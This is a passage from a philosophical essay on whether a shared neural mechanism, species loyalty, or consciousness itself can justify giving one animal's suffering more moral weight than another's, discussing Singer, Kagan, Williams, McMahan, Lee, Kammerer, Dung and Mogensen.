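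Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status. Psychological properties include conscious experience, whether or not it reduces to a function. A being's body or internal architecture can matter a great deal, but only through its effects on how the being thinks, feels and relates to others. They also infer from the argument that anyone who ranks one kind of being above another should be able to name a relevant difference between them, and that someone who can't is open to suspicion of chauvinism.

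### Is a neural mechanism like skin colour?

Whether N is merely biological depends on what consciousness is. If consciousness is the function F, an animal with a different mechanism for F is conscious too, and the difference between the rat's neurons and the octopus's has no more bearing on whether the animal feels its injury than skin colour does. If consciousness is N, the rat's neurons are what make its injury hurt, so they are highly relevant to how much the injury matters morally. Jaquet himself allows that a complex nervous system might be the basis of sentience, in which case it would not be a merely biological property.

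If Papineau is right that neither answer is correct, there is also no fact about whether N is merely biological. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle has the same problem. Papineau's silicon doppelganger meets their first condition because it has our functional organisation. But they also require the same conscious experience, and on Papineau's view there is no fact about whether the doppelganger's state counts as conscious. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether the doppelganger has the same moral status as us, though it might seem designed for such cases.

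Schwitzgebel (2023), answering an objection from the philosopher David Gunkel, points out that we don't need a full theory of moral status to know that skin colour and the Y chromosome don't ground it. He is right about skin colour, which has no role in any serious theory of consciousness. But neural mechanisms do have a role in some serious theories, so we can't dismiss N in the same way.

Suppose that F, behaviour and interests are the same in the rat and the octopus. Whether N could still be relevant depends on what "interests" means. If it refers only to what an animal tries to get or avoid, N might still matter by determining whether an aversion is felt. But Jaquet defines equal interests as those that contribute equally to well-being. If the two injuries are equally bad for the two animals in this sense, the comparison already includes whatever N contributes to experience. A vet who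 gave the rat extra weight for having N would be counting that contribution twice.

She would need a reason unrelated to how badly either animal is faring. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that social relationships can matter, so she might say that humans have a special bond with other mammals. Otherwise she has to claim that one kind of neuron is inherently worth more than another. Schwitzgebel and Garza know of no influential modern secular theory on which two beings could differ in moral status without any psychological or social difference.

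Fiction also counts against the claim. According to a report of one of Kagan's lectures, *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he said that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. Readers also think he matters without knowing what sort of neurons he has. But the story presents him as obviously conscious, so readers never have to consider whether his consciousness depends on his neurons. The example therefore supports the view that N has no value of its own, but leaves open whether N is necessary for consciousness.

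### Does "prejudice" add anything to "false"?

Kagan also objected to Singer calling speciesism a prejudice. On Kagan's account, people are prejudiced if they hold a view on evidence they would not normally consider adequate. Racists and sexists make claims about intelligence or character and stick to them even when the evidence is poor. A speciesist may simply find it intuitive that human suffering matters more. If she also gives weight to her intuitions on other moral questions, she is not applying a special standard to this one.

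According to Jaquet, Singer replied that he was not accusing speciesists of bad reasoning, and that speciesism is wrong because it violates equal consideration. If that is his only objection, calling speciesism a "prejudice" adds little except disapproval, since a careful and honest person could mistakenly hold the view.

Samuel Director, in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He calls a belief a prejudice if the believer is irrational, ignores relevant evidence and has bad motives. He lists more than twenty philosophers he considers speciesists, including Bernard Williams, who defended a prejudice in favour of human beings. Some of them seem as capable, well informed and sincere as their opponents. Anyone who recognises this can't consistently accuse them of prejudice in Director's sense, although their views may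 still be wrong. However, bias can affect what seems obvious even to a sincere expert, so his definition excludes some of what people usually call prejudice.

This subtler kind of bias matters when a view depends on intuition. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, argues that an intuition loses its force as evidence if it comes from a process that doesn't track the truth. Speciesist intuitions are suspect because they benefit the people who have them whether or not they are true, and preliminary psychological research has linked them to racist and sexist attitudes. Hopster also asks why a racist could not use Kagan's defence and claim to intuit that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. Still, showing that someone had a self-serving motive for a belief removes one reason to accept it but doesn't show that it is false.

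We can also apply Kagan's own test to a preference for N. Papineau considered the possibility that men's and women's brains carry out the same computations with different arrangements of neurons. If neuroscientists discovered this, few people would think that men could give women's pain less weight. Someone who agrees, but gives an octopus's pain less weight because its neural mechanisms differ from ours, applies different standards to the two cases, which Kagan regards as a sign of prejudice.

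She could reply that there is a relevant difference. Men and women learn the word "conscious" from one another and apply it to each other, so perhaps it refers to something they all share. Octopuses have no part in this practice. That might explain why the word fits women more clearly than octopuses, but it would be odd if an animal's pain mattered less because the animal had never talked with us.

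### Does the charge also apply to a preference for conscious beings?

Kagan thinks Singer is open to the same charge of prejudice that he makes against speciesists. Singer counts only the interests of beings that can suffer or enjoy life. Kagan says that only intuition could support this restriction, and that speciesists can appeal to intuition too. "Sentientism", as he calls Singer's view, would then be as much a prejudice as speciesism. Joseph Moore, in a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, likewise calls the restriction to sentient beings just as arbitrary as the speciesism Singer attacks.

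Singer's own explanation is that a being without sentience has no interests to consider. Kicking a stone along the road does nothing to its welfare, but a mouse would suffer if we did the same to it. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, builds a defence on this idea. He first sets out the argument that would put the two views on a par:

1. Equal interests matter equally.
2. According to sentientism, the interests of conscious beings matter more than the equal interests of non-conscious beings.
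3. So sentientism is false.

If we replace "conscious" with "human", we get the argument against speciesism. But Lee thinks the parallel fails at the second premise, which assumes that non-conscious beings have interests. Nearly everyone accepts that some non-humans have interests, since an animal in pain is worse off, but no non-conscious entity's interests are so widely accepted. For example, it is controversial whether a plant or a corporation can be better or worse off for its own sake. Some theories define well-being as knowledge, friendship or getting what one desires, but some philosophers argue that even these goods require consciousness.

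Lee therefore redefines sentientism as the view that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject. On this definition, sentientists give equal weight to all interests. A speciesist could similarly claim that only humans have interests, but she would then have to deny that a dog can be harmed.

His argument is about where the burden of proof lies, and he acknowledges that it doesn't establish sentientism. It answers Kagan's claim that the two views are equally arbitrary, since a sentientist can give a reason for the line she draws. The argument would be less effective if it became widely accepted that some non-conscious beings can fare well or badly.

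Birch's higher priority principle resembles the version of sentientism that Lee rejects, because both compare a conscious being's interests with those of a non-conscious being. But Birch requires only that the two beings behave similarly. He can therefore avoid giving unequal weight to equal interests by saying that the non-conscious being has less at stake than its behaviour suggests, or nothing at all.

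### Interests when consciousness is indeterminate

Lee's test seems to count against taxonomic chauvinism. He names octopuses and ostriches among the animals that practically everyone thinks can be better or worse off. If Birch is right that neither has N, then some beings without N clearly have interests, just as some non-humans do. By this standard, a preference for N is more like speciesism than sentientism.

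However, Lee holds that consciousness is what makes a being a welfare subject. If there is no fact about whether an octopus is conscious, there is no fact about whether it has interests, even though nearly everyone believes that it does. A type-B materialist could say that the facts don't settle whether this common belief is true. Or she could accept the belief and conclude that an animal can have interests without being determinately conscious. That would not strictly contradict Lee, because the octopus isn't determinately non-conscious either, but it would weaken the link between consciousness and interests that his defence of sentientism depends on.

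However, Lee's version of sentientism creates a problem for the determinacy multiplier. Suppose the rat's injury and the octopus's would be equally bad for them if both animals were conscious. If consciousness is F, both have interests, and equal consideration requires the vet to give their injuries equal weight. If it is N, the octopus has no interests, so its injury should get no weight. With a multiplier of 5, she gives the octopus's injury a fifth of the weight of the rat's, which is wrong in either case.

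A discount for uncertainty also gives the wrong weight whichever way the facts turn out, but it reflects how much harm the vet can expect to prevent. Once she knows that the octopus has F and lacks N, the multiplier can't be justified in this way.

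## The view that loyalty to one's own kind is legitimate

The vet could accept that the two animals' pains matter equally and still think that she, as a mammal, has a reason of her own to treat the rat first. Parents often reason this way. A mother who pays for her daughter's medicine before a stranger's doesn't believe that her daughter matters more. If a similar loyalty could extend to every being with the neural mechanism N, the vet would only have to say that the rat's neurons are like hers, not that they are worth more than the octopus's.

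### Reasons that hold for only some people

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, contrasts agent-neutral reasons, which apply to everyone, with agent-relative reasons, which apply only to those in a particular relation. If a girl falls into a pond, anyone nearby has an agent-neutral reason to pull her out, because of what she stands to lose. Her father also has an agent-relative reason, because she is his daughter.

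Agent-relative reasons can change what someone may do. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine two people drowning on one side of a pier and one on the other, with time to save only one side. A rescuer unrelated to any of them ought to save the two, but if the rescuer is the lone person's sister, it seems permissible for her to save him instead. They say she has a "reason of partiality", which comes from an attachment she values for its own sake and not merely as a means.

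A being's moral status gives everyone, even Martians, reasons to treat it in certain ways. McMahan points out that a special tie among humans would give Martians no such reasons, because they have no part in it. Martians might still have to consider our attachments to one another, much as we consider people's attachments to their pets.

The same test applies to the vet. If N gave the rat a higher status, a Martian vet with neither animal's kind of neurons would also have to treat the rat first. If the human vet's reason is loyalty, the Martian may treat either animal. Someone who appeals to loyalty therefore gives up the claim that the rat has a higher status, which makes their position easier to defend.

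### Bernard Williams and the cosmic point of view

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of loyalty to one's species in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture he delivered shortly before his death in 2003. He begins with the old belief that human beings matter to the universe. Renaissance writers who celebrated humans as the most perfect creatures held this belief, and so did Luther, who thought humans wretched. People who despair at how small we are in a vast universe make a similar assumption, since they think we fail a test of cosmic importance that does not exist.

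If there is no cosmic point of view, we can favour human beings because they are more important to us, without claiming that they are more important absolutely. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

Bernard Williams then asks why such properties should count when being human does not. One answer is that we value them, but we also value being human. Another is that the world is better for containing rational or self-aware beings. He thinks this answer brings back the cosmic point of view, as though the universe itself valued the properties that most of us happen to have.

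In an essay that Grau (2016) discusses in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Julian Savulescu replies that we can reject any cosmic order and still hold that pain is bad, and that its badness gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Bernard Williams held that people can have a reason only if they could reach it from what they already care about. Grau adds that if Savulescu's kind of reason exists, there might also be one for humans to care about humanity. Savulescu therefore can't rule out species loyalty so quickly, but this doesn't show that we have a reason to be loyal.

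### Can anyone be impartial about suffering?

Singer's theory is harder to dismiss as self-congratulation, because it ultimately bases morality on the welfare of any creature that can suffer or enjoy life. Utilitarians sometimes explain this by imagining an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Bernard Williams thinks that taking on all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on the experience would destroy the planet if they could. He sees our inability to care equally about all suffering as a condition of our sanity rather than a prejudice.

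Singer and Savulescu reply that this observer counts only suffering, whereas most utilitarians also count happiness. Singer adds that only an extreme pessimist would think the balance favours destroying the planet. Grau answers that a mind that felt all the world's suffering would be in such torment that the pleasures would hardly console it.

He may be right about such a mind, but impartial judgement doesn't require one. A health official can compare the harm done by two diseases without feeling what every patient feels. According to a review of Singer's exchanges with his critics in The New York Review of Books, Singer treats "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for the human capacity for equal concern. The vet needs this capacity only to compare two injuries. Bernard Williams's argument explains why nobody can grieve equally for every creature, but it gives her no reason to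 give the octopus's injury less weight.

### The visitors from space

Bernard Williams also imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate with them and others would resist, perhaps under the slogan "Defend humanity".

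The resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species. Bernard Williams thinks we already use this ethical idea whenever we give people special consideration because they are human. We seldom notice it because no other creature on Earth can argue from its own species membership. He then imagines that the aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone who rejects all partiality for humans might have to agree, since any hesitation could be another self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

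The story makes loyalty to humanity seem natural, but it mixes loyalty with self-defence. People may resist anyone who tries to kill them or alter their minds without consent, including other humans. So someone who gives no special weight to the human species can still object to the aliens' plan, unless their only principle is to maximise welfare. The octopus in the surgery threatens nobody and needs the same drug as the rat. The vet's choice is more like choosing which of two strangers to rescue, and the story is much less useful as a guide to that choice.

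Bernard Williams also accepts limits on species loyalty. He regards sympathy for animals as part of a humane outlook and thinks critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies. He acknowledges that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty.

### Nozick's general principle

Robert Nozick put forward a similar idea in his 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*, which argued that animals with beliefs, desires and memories have rights. *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan* (Milburn, 2018) recounts Nozick's suggestion that there may be a general principle allowing members of any species to give each other more weight than a neutral view would. Under this principle, a chimpanzee capable of ethics could favour other chimpanzees, just as humans could favour other humans.

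Nozick also suggested that we see every human, including those with severe cognitive disabilities, as part of a fabric of human history, achievements and family relations, while we see animals against a different background. He worried that this reply might be too convenient, since scoundrels can also say that some differences are too complicated to state. He thought the lack of a theory of why species membership matters showed little, because hardly anyone had tried to develop one. But Milburn notes that three decades later, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer thought the continuing lack of a convincing reason strongly suggested that there isn't one.

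According to Milburn, Nozick admitted that his arguments for favouring one's own species were weak. Nozick was also a vegetarian, and in *Constraints and Animals* he writes that animals "count for something" and that at least some of them deserve weight in our decisions. His principle would let people give extra weight to their own species without implying that other animals have no claims on us.

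### Does the argument also permit racial loyalty?

The rescuer at the pier could not justify saving one person instead of two by saying that the one belonged to her race. Pugh and colleagues use this variation to show that belonging to the same group does not by itself justify partiality, so a defender of species loyalty has to explain why species is different from race.

Bernard Williams observes that when racists and sexists have to justify themselves, they make false, self-serving claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. Savulescu objects that racists could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no further justification. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they might. But a racist who stopped offering excuses would still be wrong, and Williams himself concedes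 that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice.

He also argues that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, since they can't discuss it with us, whereas anyone who thinks this way about women or people of another race is already prejudiced. He infers that human beings will always act as trustees for other animals. The difference is important, but it doesn't obviously support partiality. We usually expect trustees to be especially careful not to favour themselves, because those in their care can't complain.

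Another approach is to ask which loyalties have value. The philosopher John Cottingham proposes that partiality is justified if it belongs in all or most plausible plans for human flourishing. Family love passes this test, and he thinks the evidence shows that people flourish more without racial favouritism. Pugh and colleagues object that this test would make racial discrimination acceptable if the evidence turned out differently. They consider an alternative test, which is whether the relationship is valuable in itself. Racial loyalty could fail the alternative test whatever its effects, but loyalty to a species could fail it too.

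### Is belonging to a species like being family?

McMahan arranges relations along a spectrum, from the tie between parent and child, which nearly everyone thinks matters morally, to shared membership of the animal kingdom, which hardly anyone thinks matters. People usually consider loyalty to one's race pernicious. Belonging to the same species is not a personal relationship, and it doesn't depend on shared values, since some humans are too cognitively impaired to share ours. McMahan concludes that it is a purely biological relation, like race as he understands it, and probably has no real moral importance.

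He also considers whether species loyalty might be useful because it encourages us to care for vulnerable humans. He thinks the harm to animals is much greater than this benefit, since the animals that suffer because we treat their interests as unimportant far outnumber the severely impaired humans who gain from our partiality.

Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that the relevant concept is the everyday one of a human being, not the biologist's concept of a species. When someone objects to nationalism by saying "But we are all human beings!", they are using a concept with moral content, connected with a way of life that humans typically share, rather than talking about chromosomes or interbreeding. McMahan replies to defences of this kind that the most severely impaired humans can't take part in that way of life, while guide dogs and much-loved pets take part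 in a good deal of it.

Grau answers that an individual without language or culture can still belong to a kind that typically has both, and that this belonging can matter. To argue against judging individuals by their kind, McMahan imagines that all humans are born sinful and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, except for one woman whom God made without sin and who has never heard of Jesus. A just God would surely not send her to hell just because other humans are sinful. But this example is about what someone deserves, and loyalty need not depend on that. Parents don't owe less to a child who will never speak. If belonging to humanity is at all like belonging to a family, Grau can resist McMahan's conclusion, but it is unclear why eight billion strangers would resemble a family.

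Pugh and his co-authors tentatively try to fill this gap with shared history. They argue that humans developed their distinctive capacities together, over a biological and cultural past that no other species fully shares. They compare this with the value a family might place on an old dining table because of what has happened around it. They admit that if the proposal fails, partiality for humanity may just be speciesism.

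### Can a shared neural mechanism ground loyalty?

Even if loyalty to humanity is legitimate, the vet needs a loyalty that includes rats and excludes octopuses. One of Savulescu's thought experiments suggests that N can't provide it. In the experiment, we discover that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. Savulescu thinks we would hardly be bothered, and concludes that species membership doesn't matter. Grau replies that the case shows only that the scientific concept of species has no moral importance, because both groups would still be human in the everyday sense. His reply protects loyalty to humanity by making what is inside people's heads irrelevant to it.

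People also don't recognise other beings as fellow possessors of N in daily life, and most have never heard of the mechanism. Bernard Williams could say that loyalty to humanity is an idea we already have, but someone would have to persuade us to adopt a loyalty to possessors of N.

Hidden facts about the body can bring people together, so the invisibility of shared neural mechanisms doesn't by itself rule out loyalty based on them. Patients with the same rare genetic disease may live in different countries and look nothing alike, but still feel a strong and legitimate loyalty to one another. However, this loyalty comes from facing the same troubles and helping each other through them. If two people had the same harmless mutation and never knew it, it is hard to see what they would owe each other because of it. The vet and the rat are more like these two people than like the patients.

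Loyalty to N would also conflict with people's attachments. If all mammals share N, someone loyal to it would have to feel closer to an unfamiliar rat than to a parrot that has lived in her home for thirty years. She would also have to feel closer to the twin sister of the imagined girl who has F without N than to the girl herself. Most people would think that living with the parrot matters more than sharing N with the rat, and that the girl is one of us as much as her sister is.

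The vet might appeal to shared ancestry instead. She and the rat are distant cousins, and both inherited N from early mammals. But she also shares a much older ancestor with the octopus, so ancestry would tie her to the octopus too, though more weakly. N would then be only a sign of how closely two animals are related. If aliens had evolved N separately, they would share our mechanism but none of our ancestry, so this reason for loyalty would not apply to them. The history that Pugh and colleagues have in mind doesn't include the rat either. They say that even chimpanzees, which share more of our past, had no part in the period when humans developed their distinctive capacities.

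Perhaps N helps us to sympathise with other mammals because their experiences resemble ours. Sympathy is a better foundation for loyalty, but it depends on what we can see. Bernard Williams jokes that friendly aliens in films tend to be furry or cute, while hostile ones are slimy or metallic. We would likewise sympathise less with an octopus because of how it looks, whatever its neurons were like. If what matters is that the rat's experience resembles ours, the vet's reason concerns its experience, and she also has to find out how far the octopus's experience resembles ours.

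A shared neural mechanism therefore seems to be a similarity rather than a relationship. It might accompany a relationship or lead people to form one, but the defences of family and species loyalty don't explain why the similarity alone should create an obligation.

### What loyalty could and could not justify

Suppose, however, that the vet's loyalty to mammals is legitimate. If the two injuries are equally bad and she has only one dose, she may give it to the rat. She might also be allowed to treat the rat when the octopus's injury is slightly worse. For example, if loyalty let her give the rat's interests 10 percent more weight, she could treat the rat when the octopus's injury was 5 percent worse, but not when it was 20 percent worse.

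Any priority for one's own kind would probably have to be small. A sister may put her brother before two strangers, but he has been part of her life in a way that the rat has not been part of the vet's. A looser tie can justify little. Pugh and colleagues think it plausible that a rescuer may save a human rather than a benevolent alien with the same mental capacities, but they think she must save the alien if the human is permanently unconscious. They also report McMahan's view that species loyalty could at most justify doing "marginally more" for our own species, without lowering what we owe to others. Qi's *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism* defends a similarly modest speciesism, in which humans have special obligations to one another, but these don't always make human interests count for more than the comparable interests of animals.

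Even if loyalty to one's own kind is legitimate, the vet may not ignore the octopus. Suppose she finds a second dose after treating the rat. She may not save it to spare the rat mild soreness the next day while the octopus is in severe pain. Singer similarly holds that parents may not buy luxuries for their children while others lack basic necessities. Defenders of partiality can accept this limit even if they reject the rest of his theory.

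Loyalty to her own kind would not permit the vet to harm the octopus for the rat's benefit either. A father may save his own daughter before a stranger's, but he may not take the other girl's kidney because his daughter needs one. Similarly, the fact that rats are her own kind would not justify the vet in injuring healthy octopuses to test an anaesthetic for rats. She would have to show that octopuses have a weaker claim against harm, for reasons that a Martian vet could also accept.

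## The view that consciousness does not carry the moral weight

Under Birch's higher priority principle, any vet, even a Martian one, should treat the rat first if only the rat consciously experienced its injury. Some philosophers reject that principle because they think consciousness makes much less moral difference than most people suppose, or none. If they are right, settling whether "conscious" refers to the function F or the neural mechanism N would not help the vet decide which animal to treat.

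### Geoffrey Lee's aliens

Suppose that human consciousness consists of neurons firing in synchrony about forty times a second, and that this firing brings together information from different parts of the mind. Suppose we then meet aliens without neurons, whose brains also bring information together and make it available for memory and action, but by some other process, so the aliens are not conscious. *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (Geoffrey Lee, 2012) argues that materialists should not see a deep difference between us and these aliens, though most people would. Geoffrey Lee is the philosopher who suggested that aliens might have "schmonsciousness"; Andrew Lee, who defends sentientism, is a different philosopher.

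Geoffrey Lee calls a state consciousness-like if its functional role is similar to the one consciousness has in humans. A being is quasi-conscious if it has a consciousness-like state that is as significant as consciousness. The ordinary view is that only conscious beings can be quasi-conscious. Lee defends deflationary pluralism, on which a being could be quasi-conscious without being conscious. Deflationary pluralists accept that consciousness exists and is important, and deny only that it stands out from all similar states.

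Like the aliens, the octopus has F without N. If Lee is right, it might lack consciousness but have something equally significant. This could be true even if "conscious" had a precise meaning that excluded octopuses, because on Lee's view the line between the conscious and the non-conscious need not be significant. Papineau, by contrast, thinks the question whether the octopus is conscious may have no answer.

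A milder version of the view concerns creatures that only just count as conscious. Suppose that lobsters are such creatures, and that another community has a word that works almost exactly like our "conscious" but doesn't apply to them. Both communities say that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive if they feel "conscious" pain, but only ours concludes that boiling them is wrong. Common sense suggests that the other community has missed something, but Lee expects most materialists to disagree on reflection, since it is hard to see how two properties that differ so slightly could differ greatly in significance.

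### An observer without experience

Lee's argument for the more ambitious claim about aliens has five premises:

1. If materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical or functional property.
2. Introspection doesn't reveal the nature of this property.
3. The significance of a complex property depends on its nature, and perhaps also on its physical context.
4. Someone who knows the property's nature from the outside is therefore better placed than we are to judge its significance.
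5. From the outside, some consciousness-like properties look as significant as consciousness.

To support the last two premises, Lee imagines a brilliant scientist who has no experiences but knows everything about how human and alien brains work. Lee doubts that this scientist would find anything special in us that the aliens lack. Lee measures a property's significance by how much it helps to explain. Consciousness helps to explain what humans do and believe, but the aliens' own states explain what they do and believe about equally well.

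The philosopher John Hawthorne objects to judging a property's significance from the outside. Truth may also be a complex relation between sentences and the world, and presumably many other relations differ from it only slightly. If someone tells me that my hair is on fire, I care whether that is true, not whether it has some similar property that false sentences can also have, even though an outside observer might see nothing special about truth. Lee answers that if a property's significance depends on its nature, knowing its nature must help us judge its significance, and that nobody has explained how we could learn its significance from the inside. This reply shifts the burden of proof but doesn't explain why we are right to care about truth, and Lee accepts that a full answer would have to examine each concept separately.

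Functionalists object that the aliens are conscious because they have the right functional organisation. Lee replies by comparing a human baby with an android that has beliefs and desires like an adult's. If both are conscious because of some function they share, that function must be very abstract, and a bumblebee or a smartphone might have it too. He prefers to say that the baby and the android resemble human adults in different ways and have equally significant states, even if only one is conscious. The objection makes little difference to the octopus's moral status, since the octopus would be conscious if functionalists are right and might be quasi-conscious if Lee is.

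### From significance in nature to moral significance

Lee defends deflationary pluralism only about descriptive significance, which is how deep a division in nature a property marks. He leaves moral significance for another occasion, but observes that people usually base the moral difference on a natural one. They think a zombie's "pain" is nothing like real pain and therefore isn't bad. If the aliens' states are a great deal like ours, this reason for giving them less weight no longer applies.

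Someone could still hold that consciousness has special moral importance even if it doesn't mark a deep division in nature. Promises don't mark one either, yet whether someone made a promise or only nearly made one can matter a great deal. But we can explain why promises matter, for example because other people rely on them. A materialist who gives the rat priority would need a comparable explanation of why N matters, and could no longer provide it by appealing to how different the rat's pain is from the octopus's state.

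The imaginary scientist is also a less reliable judge of morality than of explanation. A scientist who has never felt anything might see nothing bad in human pain or its alien counterpart, and would then rate them equally only because it gave neither any weight. To show that the aliens' states matter as much as ours, Lee's argument would need an observer who could recognise that pain is bad and still find no relevant difference between the two. Lee also admits that explanatory power isn't quite what he meant when he thought of consciousness as significant. He thinks consciousness might have been significant in his original sense even if it had no effects.

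### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob are materialists who agree about what a computer is made of and how it works. Alice thinks some of its computations are sufficient for consciousness. Bob disagrees, perhaps because he thinks consciousness requires living tissue or a more detailed imitation of the human nervous system. HKU-AIH Lab's *It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* uses their disagreement to argue that if materialism is true, it makes no ethical difference which of them is right.

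Alice and Bob will agree about whether the computer has a given property if we describe that property in physical or functional terms. Neither of them believes that it could have non-physical properties as well. The only remaining question seems to be whether our concept of consciousness refers to one of the properties they both know the computer has, which is a question about the concept rather than the computer.

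The second step is that the answer can't settle whether the computer has moral status. A being with moral status matters in its own right and for its own sake, so its status can't depend on how human concepts happen to work.

Andreas Mogensen makes a very similar argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He suspects that anyone who knows all the physical facts about a system and still wonders whether it is conscious is either thinking like a dualist or asking how to use the word "conscious". He finds it hard to believe that anything morally important could depend on how to use a word.

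HKU-AIH Lab's abstract cites Papineau's forthcoming paper, *Consciousness Is Not the Key to Moral Standing*, for a comparable ethical view. The lab disagrees with him about whether the question dividing Alice and Bob has an answer. It allows that one of them may be right and the other wrong, but holds that the computer's moral status doesn't depend on which of them is right.

The same reasoning seems to apply to animals. Two vets might agree that the octopus has F and lacks N but disagree about whether it is conscious. On this argument, their disagreement gives neither of them a reason to treat the rat before the octopus. If they disagree about whether the octopus has F, their dispute is about the octopus, and further experiments could help to settle it.

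One reply to the argument is that facts about words can be evidence of what matters. Suppose a doctor's note tells two nurses to give a patient adrenaline. The nurses agree about which chemicals are in every bottle in the cupboard but disagree about which chemical "adrenaline" refers to. The word's meaning doesn't affect what each drug would do, but the nurses need to know it because the doctor knows what the patient needs and used that word to tell them. Similarly, if we know that consciousness matters, discovering that consciousness is F would tell us that F matters. F would matter because of what it is, and the meaning of "conscious" would only have helped us find this out.

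This reply succeeds only if the word "consciousness" has a definite meaning and we have good reason to trust the claim that consciousness matters, as the nurses have good reason to trust the doctor. If Papineau is right that the word has no definite meaning, the note could equally well refer to either of two bottles. Whether we have good reason to trust the claim depends on how we know that consciousness matters.

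The vets could also drop the word "conscious" and argue directly about whether F or N is morally important. According to the abstract, even if Alice and Bob's disagreement is really a moral one, that would not rescue the usual view. For the vets, a moral disagreement would at least make the issue clearer, because the vet who favoured N would have to explain why this mechanism mattered in itself, without assuming that it was the one that produced experience.

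### What introspection can show

Kammerer thinks materialists can't rely on having felt pain to know that it is bad, although most people would say that this is how they know. When we introspect, pain seems to be a simple, non-physical state that we know immediately. Materialists believe that pain is not like this. If introspection misleads us about what pain is, Kammerer argues, we should not trust it when it suggests that pain has a special value because it is conscious.

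Kammerer concludes that our belief in the special value of phenomenal consciousness loses its main support, though this does not show that the belief is false. Dung reports that Kammerer thinks the belief would then be in the same position as other moral convictions that once seemed obvious, such as the ancient Greeks' acceptance of slavery. Kammerer adds that we form our concepts of experience through introspection, so they inherit its mistakes. This also casts doubt on intuitions about imaginary cases, if those intuitions rely on the same concepts. He is more attracted to strong illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, which would mean that it can't give anything value.

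Dung replies that introspection is unreliable about the nature of consciousness, such as whether it can be reduced to anything physical, but reliable about some other things. Materialists accept that people usually know when they are in pain or seeing a red tomato. Dung argues that a judgement about value is more like the judgement that one is in pain. Someone whose foot hurts thinks something like "whatever this is, it is bad". That thought doesn't imply that the pain is non-physical, so it can be true even if materialism is true.

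Dung also considers a subtler objection, that pain may seem bad only because we imagine it as something non-physical. If we thought of it as a process that makes information available throughout the brain, we might see no reason to care about it. He answers that we judge pain to be bad because of how it feels, without relying on any theory of what it is. This seems right about someone with a burnt hand, who doesn't need a theory of consciousness to find the pain awful and wouldn't find it less awful if she accepted materialism.

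Kammerer argues, however, that Dung is defending a weaker claim than the one Kammerer attacked. Dung's "weak sentientism" is the view that consciousness itself contributes to value or moral status in some cases. Kammerer's target is "distinctive sentientism", the view that conscious states have a role that the most similar non-conscious states lack. He compares this with sexism. Men have rights, but none that women lack, and conscious pain could likewise matter without mattering more than a very similar non-conscious state.

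Dung's reply is much less persuasive against this target. I may learn by introspection that my own pain is bad, but I can't use introspection to compare it with the state of an octopus that has F without N. The vet needs such a comparison to decide whether the octopus's state matters less than the rat's.

Familiar examples don't show whether the function (F), the mechanism (N) or both matter morally. Dung supports sentientism by pointing out that an operation is less bad for a patient under anaesthetic, and that we worry about the unhappiness of a conscious patient who is completely paralysed but not about that of a patient in a coma. But if the workspace theory is right, general anaesthesia and coma disrupt both F and N, so the examples show only that something people lose when they become unconscious matters a great deal.

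Dung's formula, "whatever this is, it is bad", faces a further difficulty. In the interview, Mogensen uses almost the same thought, about a pain in his knee, to illustrate why there may be no fact about which property we are referring to. If "this" doesn't refer to F or N in particular, there is also no fact about which of them I have judged to be bad. Dung can appeal to his functional account of the concept of consciousness, but he would then need to show that the thought about my foot refers to the same functional property. Otherwise, by protecting introspection from Kammerer's second argument in this way, he makes it vulnerable to the first.

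### Preferences, autonomy and functional capacities

If consciousness isn't what gives a being special moral importance, something else might be, such as having preferences. 80,000 Hours' interview with Mogensen contains a simple argument for this, which he does not fully accept. It starts from the premise that anything we can benefit or harm deserves some moral concern. According to one influential theory, a life goes better when the person's desires are fulfilled. So if a being without consciousness can have desires, it can deserve moral concern.

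The argument depends on what a desire is. On a behavioural account, wanting something means being motivated to act in ways one believes will bring it about. The octopus that tries to escape injury would probably have a desire in this sense, whether or not it is conscious. But many philosophers who study groups think that companies literally have goals, so Microsoft would have desires too. The account also makes it hard to explain how someone can choose to go to a boring meeting when she does not want to.

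Mogensen prefers to say that the desires that matter for welfare involve positive emotion or some other "affective" state, a category that includes moods and pains. He thinks it is an open question whether such states can be unconscious. If your steering failed at 60 miles an hour, you might concentrate so hard on stopping the car that you realised only afterwards how terrified you were, and that you had been screaming. You may have had the emotion without experiencing it, or you may have experienced it faintly without paying attention to it. Even if some of a conscious person's emotions are unconscious, it doesn't follow that a being with no experiences could have emotions.

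Autonomy is another possible basis for moral status. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen describes Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She acts on rational reflection, judges reliably what is worth doing and understands her situation, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. None of this implies that she has feelings. Mogensen argues that without feelings she couldn't be better or worse off, because what is good for someone has to resonate with them emotionally. But he thinks we could still wrong her by interfering with her choices.

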